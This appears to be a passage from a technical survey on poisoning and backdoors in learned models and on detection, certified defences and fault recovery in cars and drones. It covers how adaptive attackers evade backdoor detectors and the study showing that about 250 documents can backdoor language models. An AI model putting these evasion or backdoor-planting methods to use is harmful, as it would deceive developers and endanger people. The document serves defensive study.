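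Both methods do much worse when the attacker adapts to them. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against a subtler kind of poisoning, in classes with 100 poisoned images each. The researchers specified which class was poisoned and set the detector to flag 135 images. In most tests it found none of the poisoned ones, although a random choice of 135 would have found at least 15 on average.

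Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed poisoning that keeps the two groups close together in the features. It evaded detectors of this kind with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images, even though the attacker controlled only a small part of the data and not the training. Poisoning therefore often separates the groups, but it doesn't have to. A clean result from either detector is good evidence against simple poisoning but weak evidence against poisoning by an attacker who knows the detector.

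### Testing inputs while the machine runs

Another approach checks each new input for a trigger. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend the input with various other images and check how much the model's answer changes. Blending a stop sign with a picture of a lorry should change the answer. If the answer stays "speed limit" whichever image is added, a trigger is probably controlling it.

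The software measures the confusion by the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a blended clean image gives four classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Its entropy is 1.85 bits. A blended image with a trigger might give 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, for an entropy of 0.24 bits. The software averages the entropy over many blends and raises an alarm if the average is unusually low. This takes a lot of computation. If a camera takes ten images a second and the software makes ten blends of each, it would have to run the model 100 extra times every second.

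The test relies on the trigger working on almost any image and surviving the blending. A trigger that works only on stop signs may stop working once another picture covers part of the sign, and the entropy will look normal. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that an attacker who retrains the model can make the entropies of clean and triggered images nearly identical, while the trigger still works about 95 per cent of the time. The attacker needs access to the model as well as the data, so this weakness matters most when a developer obtains a finished model from someone else.

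### Voting by separately trained models

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own contents, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

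Suppose 50 models look at a sign, and 38 vote "stop", nine vote "speed limit" and three vote for other classes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After 14 changes the vote is 24 to 23, so "stop" still wins, but a fifteenth could reverse the result. The system can therefore certify "stop" against any 14 additions or removals, whichever examples the attacker chooses. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may move to a different part of the training data, so the certificate covers seven altered images.

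The method lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The certificate in the table is the number of changes the system could withstand while still classifying at least half the test images correctly.

| What the attacker can change | Parts | Accuracy on clean data | Certificate |
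|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 89.2% | 20 additions or removals |
| Images and labels | 100 | 55.9% | 4 additions or removals |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 changed labels |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 changed labels |

Ordinary networks reach about 99 per cent on these signs. With 100 parts, each model had only about nine images per class, and both the accuracy and the certificate fell. The results for changed labels are better because every model can learn from all the images and needs labels only from its own part. Learning from all the images is safe only if the developer trusts them.

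A certificate of 20 is small, about 0.05 per cent of the training set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger ones by using each example in several models in a controlled way. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the most efficient learner needs n examples to make an accurate prediction, a training set of N examples can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting among models that learn that efficiently is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

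The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the models must read the triggered image correctly when no training data are poisoned. If the sticker hides half the sign, even a clean model may misread it. The defense is also hard to use in a car, because the car would have to run dozens of networks at once and a simple vote does not directly apply to outputs such as a steering angle.

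### The 250-document study

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

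The backdoor had a narrow effect, making the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Smaller experiments tested backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. This pattern therefore has wider support than the figure of 250, which comes from the gibberish test.

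Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers was already getting their material into a training set, rather than the number of examples they needed.

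The result may not carry over to driving or robot models, for several reasons. Anyone can publish text that a language-model developer may later collect, but a carmaker gets much of its data from its own vehicles and suppliers, which are harder for an outsider to reach. An attack meant to make a language model produce gibberish succeeds with almost any nonsense, whereas one meant to make a robot pick up the wrong object has to produce a precise series of movements. A physical object used as a trigger also looks different depending on distance, angle and light, while a trigger phrase is identical every time.

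Robot datasets can be tiny, which favours the attacker because a few poisoned recordings may be a large share of the data. *State Backdoor* (2026) used only 100 real recordings for each of five robot-arm tasks, and its main experiments poisoned 10 per cent of the data, or about ten recordings per task. Robot developers therefore cannot assume that an attacker would need at least 250 poisoned examples.

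### Poisoned driving and robot models

Direct evidence on machines that move is more limited, and much of it comes from simulation. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) reports that placing a traffic cone in four real driving scenes reliably triggered the backdoor in a poisoned lane detector. The researchers also collected 50 real samples with a trigger that looked like mud. The traffic cone trials show that a trigger can work through a real camera, although later software might still reject a false lane line before the car follows it.

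*BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a driving world model, which predicts how a scene will develop so that other software can plan a path. The trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, changed the driving output in 86 per cent of cases, while predictions without it stayed about as accurate as before. The 86 per cent figure refers to the software's output, not the movement of a real car. A similar rider in blue clothes also set off the backdoor in 25 per cent of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31 per cent, so ordinary testing with enough riders and bicycles might expose it.

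*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes backdoors in end-to-end driving software that are triggered by how other vehicles move rather than by the presence of a particular object. Checking images one at a time would probably miss such a trigger, because each image shows only normal traffic.

Researchers have also poisoned vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) used simulations and physical robots to test a backdoor that makes a robot carry out a long series of actions chosen by the attacker.

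*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared such attacks in simulation, with 1 per cent of the demonstrations poisoned. Two earlier attacks made the robot complete the attacker's task in only 8 to 18 per cent of attempts, averaged over four sets of tasks for each model. A new attack reached 75 to 80 per cent, but it requires the attacker to control the model's final training as well as some of the data. The paper also reports successful trials on a real robot.

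These figures suggest that poisoning alone is still an unreliable way to make a robot perform a chosen task when only 1 per cent of the data is poisoned. The attacks also affected performance on normal tasks, where average success was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than for clean models with the earlier attacks and 3 to 4 points lower with the new one. The comparison is rough because the scores for clean models came from other publications, which may have used different test procedures. A developer would also need a trustworthy clean model to notice such a drop.

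### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

All the detectors described above look for traces that a backdoor might leave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors leave no traces that a practical test can find. The attacker in the paper is a dishonest company that trains the model for a customer, so it has much more control than an attacker who only supplies some of the data.

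They proved two main results, with different premises:

| | Tests on the model's answers | Inspection of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain simple networks with one hidden layer |
| Mathematical premise | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems, such as finding short vectors in lattices, are too hard to solve |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | Only the random numbers used in training |
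| What the customer cannot do | Find an input on which the backdoor changes the answer | Tell the model from an honestly trained one |

The first result uses a digital signature as the trigger. The model contains a hidden check that changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If guessing a signature meant finding one pattern of 128 bits, a customer who tried a billion patterns a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Someone who inspected the model's weights might notice the hidden check but could not activate it without the key.

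The second result rules out even that kind of inspection, because no efficient test will distinguish the model from a clean one even if the customer has the complete model and the training data. But the proof does not cover the deep networks that cars use for perception, whose layers all change together over many rounds of training. Both results also concern small, exact changes to a digital input. Camera noise could spoil such changes on a real road sign, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make a signature trigger less fragile.

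An attacker who can only poison data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails.

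Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a learnable secret rule, the poisoned models were 86 to 94 per cent accurate at telling triggers from other inputs, and the defender's reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. However, the defender needs examples already marked as triggers or non-triggers, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists will rarely have them. The theorem also does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule.

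### Provenance, signing and retraining

Data provenance is a record of where each example came from and who has changed it since. If a supplier is found to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to remove everything from that supplier and train again. Provenance could also strengthen the voting defence. If all of one supplier's examples go into the same part of the training data, that supplier can change only one vote, however many examples it poisons. This works only if the attacker cannot pose as several suppliers.

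Digital signatures can protect the record and the data from later changes, but a dishonest annotator can sign a false label, just as a sensor can sign a false reading.

A dishonest trainer can plant the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues while using exactly the data the customer supplied, so clean, signed data does not rule them out. The customer would also have to verify the training. In principle, the trainer can prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof also requires an agreed training program, so it helps less when the customer is paying for the trainer's expertise.

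Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor from a delivered model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any neural network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A customer might notice that the weights never change, but would still have the backdoor. Training a new model from scratch, with trusted data, code and random numbers, avoids the dishonest trainer.

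If starting again is too expensive, the customer can add random noise to each input and average the model's answers over many noisy copies. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input by a small enough amount, even if the customer never finds it. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

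## From an alarm to a safe response

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine responds in time and the response is safer than carrying on. The right response depends on the situation as well as the fault. A drone that loses satellite positioning over an empty field can hover, but a car that loses track of its position in the middle lane of a motorway cannot safely stop there.

### Resilience as performance over time

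Resilience is the ability to keep operating acceptably under bad data and to recover afterwards. Engineers often measure it by plotting a machine's performance after a disturbance to see how far it falls, how long it stays low and how fully it returns. The area between the normal level and the plotted curve is the total performance loss.

Suppose interference affects two drones, and we measure performance as each drone's maximum safe speed relative to normal. Drone A drops to 40 per cent for 10 seconds, then returns to full speed. Drone B drops only to 80 per cent but stays there. After one minute, drone A has lost the equivalent of 6 seconds of normal flight (60 per cent of 10 seconds). Drone B has lost 12 seconds (20 per cent of 60 seconds), and its loss keeps growing while its speed remains reduced.

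Robustness means performance falls little in the first place, so drone B is more robust but less resilient. Fault tolerance means the machine keeps working correctly despite a specified set of faults. Three speed sensors with a median voter are fault-tolerant, but the design may have no way to recover after a second fault. Ferreira and colleagues treat detection and recovery as equally necessary for fault tolerance, and note that most research on monitoring learned models covers only detection.

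The area is a poor measure of safety because it counts a crash only as lost time. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) instead sets conditions for the recovery of a drone that has lost track of its place in a swarm. The drone must avoid every unsafe state, return to its operating region and then rejoin the others. Since the drone's exact position is unknown, the software works with the set of all zones where the drone might be.

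### Seven responses, from mild to severe

| Response | What it needs from the detector | How it can make matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sensor less weight | How unreliable the sensor has become | A biased or forged value still affects the estimate |
| Exclude the sensor | Which sensor is bad | The software may exclude the only good one |
| Replace it with a model-based estimate | Which sensor is bad and when the bad data began | The estimate drifts away from the truth |
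| Restrict speed or area | What the machine can still sense, and how far away | A slow car can be a hazard in fast traffic |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A state estimate accurate enough to switch in time | Both controllers may use the same false data |
| Enter a minimal risk condition | Which sensors and controls still work | The machine may stop or land in a dangerous place |
| Hand over to a person | What is wrong, early enough for the person to act | The person may misread the situation |

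Reducing a sensor's weight works well for noise but not for bias. If a car averages two speed sensors and one reads 2.0 m/s too high, the average is 1.0 m/s too high. Giving the bad sensor a quarter of the other's weight cuts the error to 0.4 m/s, and excluding it removes the error. But the system must first identify which sensor is faulty, and excluding it leaves fewer sensors to detect the next fault.

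A model-based estimate can keep a machine operating without the excluded sensor. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives the example of a drone that receives a false satellite altitude and begins to descend. The software detects that the reported altitude does not fit the motor commands and uses an altitude predicted by a physical model to return the drone to its original height.

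Replacing an image does not help when the image is accurate but shows something the model has never learned. The machine instead has to slow down, keep its distance or stop. Ferreira and colleagues advise that the response to a new kind of object should not depend on getting a better answer from the model.

A speed limit can compensate for a sensor's shorter range. Suppose a degraded lidar detects obstacles only up to 40 metres away. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance only below about 19 m/s (69 km/h). To set this limit, the software needs the sensor's remaining range, which a "lidar degraded" warning does not include.

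### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers have verified. A small decision program lets the complex controller run while the simple one could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to the simple one just before it no longer could.

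If the simple controller only brakes, with the same reaction time and deceleration as before, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before braking starts and another 33 metres before it stops. The decision program must therefore switch to it by the time a stationary obstacle is 43 metres away.

Simplex protects against a bad controller, but not against false data that the decision program also uses. If the measured distance is 5 metres too long, the program switches at a true distance of 38 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The designer can add the largest plausible sensor error to the switching distance, which makes it 48 metres here. This margin covers only errors up to the assumed limit, so an independent distance sensor is a better safeguard against forged data.

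### Stopping safely and handing over

A minimal risk condition is a stable state that a machine enters when it cannot continue its task. For a car, this could mean stopping in its lane or pulling over to the hard shoulder. The shoulder is usually the safer place to stop, but to reach it the car must locate the lane, the shoulder and nearby traffic, which may be impossible after a serious sensor fault.

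An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a mistaken diagnosis can make this response dangerous. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Staying still would have been much safer, but the robotaxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

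Drones have a similar problem. *SpecGuard* warns that an automatic landing after an attack may put the drone down in a hazardous place or deliver it to the attacker.

Handing control to a person works only if someone is available, has time to act and can tell which instruments to trust. A remote operator who sees the same false position may repeat the computer's mistake. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a significant gap in research on how people respond to false satellite signals, and uses a simulator to observe student pilots' responses.

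### The time budget

An autonomous system has to detect an error and finish responding before the error uses up the machine's safety margin. For example, a 1.8-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.0-metre-wide lane has a margin of 0.6 metres on each side. If a forged signal shifts the car's estimated position sideways by 0.5 metres every second, and the steering follows the estimate, the car reaches the edge of the lane after 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 seconds.

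Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to diagnose the fault, switch to other sensors and correct its steering, and keeps drifting at the same rate until the correction is complete. The alarm threshold then determines whether the car stays in its lane.

| Alarm threshold (m) | Time of alarm (s) | Car's offset after the reaction (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 m to spare |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.60 | Reaches the edge |
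| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.15 m over the edge |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.65 m over the edge |

A detector with a 1-metre threshold is useless here, even if it catches every attack, because the car leaves its lane 0.8 seconds before the alarm. The highest usable threshold is the margin minus how much the error grows during the reaction, or 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 metres.

A lower threshold causes more false alarms. If healthy position readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, a threshold of 0.35 metres flags about 8 per cent of them. The designer may therefore need a more accurate position sensor or a faster reaction, or may have to allow automatic driving only in wider lanes.

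When several parts of a system must recover together, the slowest one can use up all the time available for a safe recovery. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example with three connected subsystems under attack at once. Two could recover in 0.0116 seconds, but the third needed 0.140 seconds, and the average temperature fell below the safety limit.

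Faults can also occur one after another. *GeoShield* (2025), which deals with control systems spread over several regions, sets a maximum recovery time for each fault, so a series of faults can keep the system in recovery for that time multiplied by the number of faults. A margin that is sufficient for one recovery may be too small for several in a row.

### How long can an estimate last without its sensor?

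A car that stops using its satellite receiver can continue on inertial data only until the accumulated errors described earlier become too large. The table shows three typical sources of error, with invented sizes. The tilt error matters because an accelerometer that is not quite level registers a small part of gravity as forward acceleration.

| Source of position error | After 5 s (m) | After 10 s (m) | After 30 s (m) | After 60 s (m) |
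|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed wrong by 0.1 m/s | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6 |
| Accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s² | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Tilt wrong by 0.1 degrees | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 31 |
| All three in the same direction | 0.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 55 |

The combined error reaches 0.6 metres after about 4 seconds. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 3.8 seconds to react and stop, so the estimate stays usable just long enough for an emergency stop. Other measurements, such as wheel speed or the position of lane markings, can extend this time considerably.

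For this reason, long attacks are harder to withstand. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that methods relying on an extended Kalman filter's predictions did worse during prolonged attacks. The tests used a simulated cart balancing a pole, so they do not show how long a real vehicle could keep operating under attack.

The estimate also has to start from good data. In the earlier example of a slowly drifting speed sensor, the CUSUM raised the alarm after 35 seconds, when the speed estimate was already wrong by 3.3 m/s. If the software excludes the sensor but keeps that estimate, the position error grows by another 33 metres in the next 10 seconds.

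To correct its estimate, the system can return to one stored before the bad data began and recalculate everything since then from the remaining sensors and the model. With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², recalculating 35 seconds of data adds a speed error of only 0.35 m/s. The software therefore needs to store past data and determine when the bad data began.

### Recovering a vehicle under attack

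Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, describe a recovery system called DeLorean, which they presented in its final form in 2024. It works with an existing attack detector, in four steps:

1. During normal operation, it records the vehicle's state in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, and deletes an old window once the next one ends without an alarm.
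2. After an alarm, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and keeps the previous one.
3. It looks for sensors whose readings have been changing abnormally over the last four time steps, and excludes those sensors.
4. It estimates the missing quantities by moving the stored state forward with a model, combines them with live data from the remaining sensors, and steers the vehicle back towards its route.

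The researchers chose the window length by measuring how long a slow attack could go undetected. Attacks on satellite positions went undetected longest, at 15 to 18 seconds. But a new window may begin in the middle of an attack, so the previous one can still contain false data. This happened when they gradually increased a bias in a simulated drone's sensors. The drone recovered anyway because the attack had moved it only 3.3 metres off course, which is a small error in open air but more than a lane's width on a road.

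Identifying the bad sensors makes a large difference to mission completion. The table shows the share of simulated missions completed when the attacker controlled different numbers of the five sensor types. Software sensors replace readings with a model's predictions, PID-Piper uses a learned controller, and the third method excludes every sensor after any alarm.

| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Exclude every sensor | DeLorean |
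|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Excluding every sensor worsens control unnecessarily when most of them still work. In one test, a real drone under attack was supposed to climb to 10 metres, but with all its sensors excluded it rose to 18 metres because the software had no altitude reading. In a similar mission with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path.

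In tests on three real drones and a rover, DeLorean enabled the vehicles to complete every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack, and 80 per cent of missions with all five under attack. The researchers counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished less than 10 metres from its destination. DeLorean used 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of the processor's time, and recovery increased battery use by 14 to 22 per cent. The researchers altered the sensor readings in software instead of transmitting forged signals, and the routes had no obstacles.

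SpecGuard, from some of the same researchers, adds 12 rules for recovery, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area. During training, its learned controller was scored on how well it followed each rule, not just pass or fail. With pass-or-fail scoring, the vehicle broke about a quarter of the rules even without an attack.

In simulations with an attack on one sensor, vehicles using SpecGuard completed 92 per cent of missions. Those using DeLorean completed about 46 per cent in the same tests, compared with the 93 per cent its developers had previously reported. The new tests included obstacles and required the vehicle to finish within 5 metres of its target. Recovery rates are therefore hard to interpret without the test conditions, even when the same team runs both tests.

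SpecGuard's results also suggest that an accurate state estimate is not enough. With SpecGuard's estimator and the original controller, only 46 per cent of missions succeeded, because that controller made excessive corrections.

There is less evidence from real vehicles. A drone and a rover fitted with SpecGuard each attempted 20 missions. The drone completed 18 and the rover completed all 20, with SpecGuard using 14 to 15 per cent of the processor's time. Neither crashed, but 40 missions without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 7 per cent. SpecGuard was designed for attacks on one sensor at a time. When the researchers attacked the satellite receiver and gyroscope together in simulation, the drone broke its rules in 24 per cent of cases.

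Newer systems are designed to respond without waiting for an alarm. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a drone's controller in simulation with full information about each attack, including which sensor's readings are false and by how much. A second program then learns to infer the same information from recent sensor data, so the controller can respond without a separate detector.

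This protects the controller's inputs but not its outputs. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) tested attacks that change a command after the controller has calculated it. With one command corrupted, ARMOR completed 50 per cent of missions. Their system, ASGARD, which adds a program that corrects commands before they reach the motors, completed 95 per cent.

Drones in a swarm can share a trusted position reference. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) considers an attacker who shifts the reported positions of the whole swarm together, so the distances between drones still look right. In simulation, drones with an independent position reference kept their error to 0.45 metres, and the others kept theirs to 0.56 metres by measuring their distances from the rest of the swarm.

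### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The flight computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent and rejected them. Within seconds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a simpler mode without automatic protection against a stall, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft manually at night and in turbulence.

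The probes recovered in about a minute, but by then the pilot had pulled the nose up and the aircraft was stalling. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The crew did not follow the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to hold a known pitch angle and engine thrust. This keeps the speed safe without measuring it.

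BEA's 2012 final report lists the lack of a clear display of the airspeed inconsistency as a contributing factor. The computers had the information the pilots needed most, but the pilots mainly saw the effects of the inconsistency, such as the autopilot disconnecting.

A data check also made the stall warning misleading. The computers treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which is reasonable for an aircraft on the ground. In the deep stall, the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the measured speed rose above that limit and the warning started again.

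The detector worked, and the loss was not inevitable, since crews on other flights had kept control after similar failures. But the pilots had to take over a difficult task with little explanation. An automatic fallback could in principle have held the pitch and thrust while the probes were blocked, because holding them does not require an airspeed reading.

### What false alarms cost

The response to a false alarm can cause harm. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars in the United States because a communication fault between two chips could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into other Tesla cars after 354 complaints of needless braking in nine months, although it knew of no crashes.

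Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can be worse than the false alarms themselves. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The developers were concerned about false alarms, so they had the software wait one second before braking hard. According to the NTSB, the software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, so the wait left only 0.2 seconds to brake. Braking immediately might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

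Whether a monitor reduces harm depends on how dangerous its response is. The earlier detector raised 10 false alarms and 0.99 real ones in 10,000 hours. If an undetected fault leads to a crash one time in ten, and a timely response always prevents it, the detector prevents about 0.1 crashes in that time. If a needless response causes a crash once in 1,000 times, the false alarms cause 0.01 crashes, and the detector makes the car much safer overall. If a needless response causes a crash once in 50 times, as hard braking in dense traffic might, the false alarms cause 0.2 crashes, and the car would be safer without the detector.

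Designers can use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for severe responses. A small residual might reduce a sensor's weight and increase the following distance, while a large one that other sensors confirm might trigger a stop. A second check before a severe response can help if there is time. In simulated wind, DeLorean, which uses a separate diagnosis step, triggered needless recoveries in 1 of 20 missions, compared with 3 or 4 of 20 for methods based on residuals alone. These samples are small, so the difference is only tentative evidence for separate diagnosis.

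An attacker can also trigger false alarms. In the systems that GeoShield covers, a missing message makes a region switch to a safe mode, so an attacker can force needless switches by delaying messages. GeoShield limits how many messages one computer can delay or drop in a given period.

### What the standards ask a developer to show

Three documents cover monitoring and fallback in automated vehicles. All three call for evidence from the developer, and none sets a minimum detection rate for all monitors.

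ISO 21448 requires the developer to identify triggering conditions such as fog, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown scenarios. If the risk is too high, the developer can improve the sensors, restrict where the system operates or hand control to the driver. The evidence for fog might show that the car detects its reduced sensor range early enough to slow down. The developer must also keep looking for hazards once the vehicles are in use.

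ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles mentioned earlier, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the AI components meet the vehicle's safety requirements. The argument can include measures outside the model, such as a monitor or a backup system. If it relies on a monitor, the developer needs evidence that the monitor catches enough of the model's dangerous errors.

The safety standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so the developer cannot rely on an attentive driver to take over. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which must cover faults and degraded operation. The developer must also measure whether the argument's assumptions hold in use. If the developer assumes one needless stop per 1,000 hours and its vehicles make five, it has to revise the safety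 case.

Turning a safety goal into a rule that a monitor can check may be the hardest part. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. The monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A car, however, has to distinguish a pedestrian from a harmless plastic bag, which usually takes a learned model. A rule that uses the model's output fails whenever the model is wrong.
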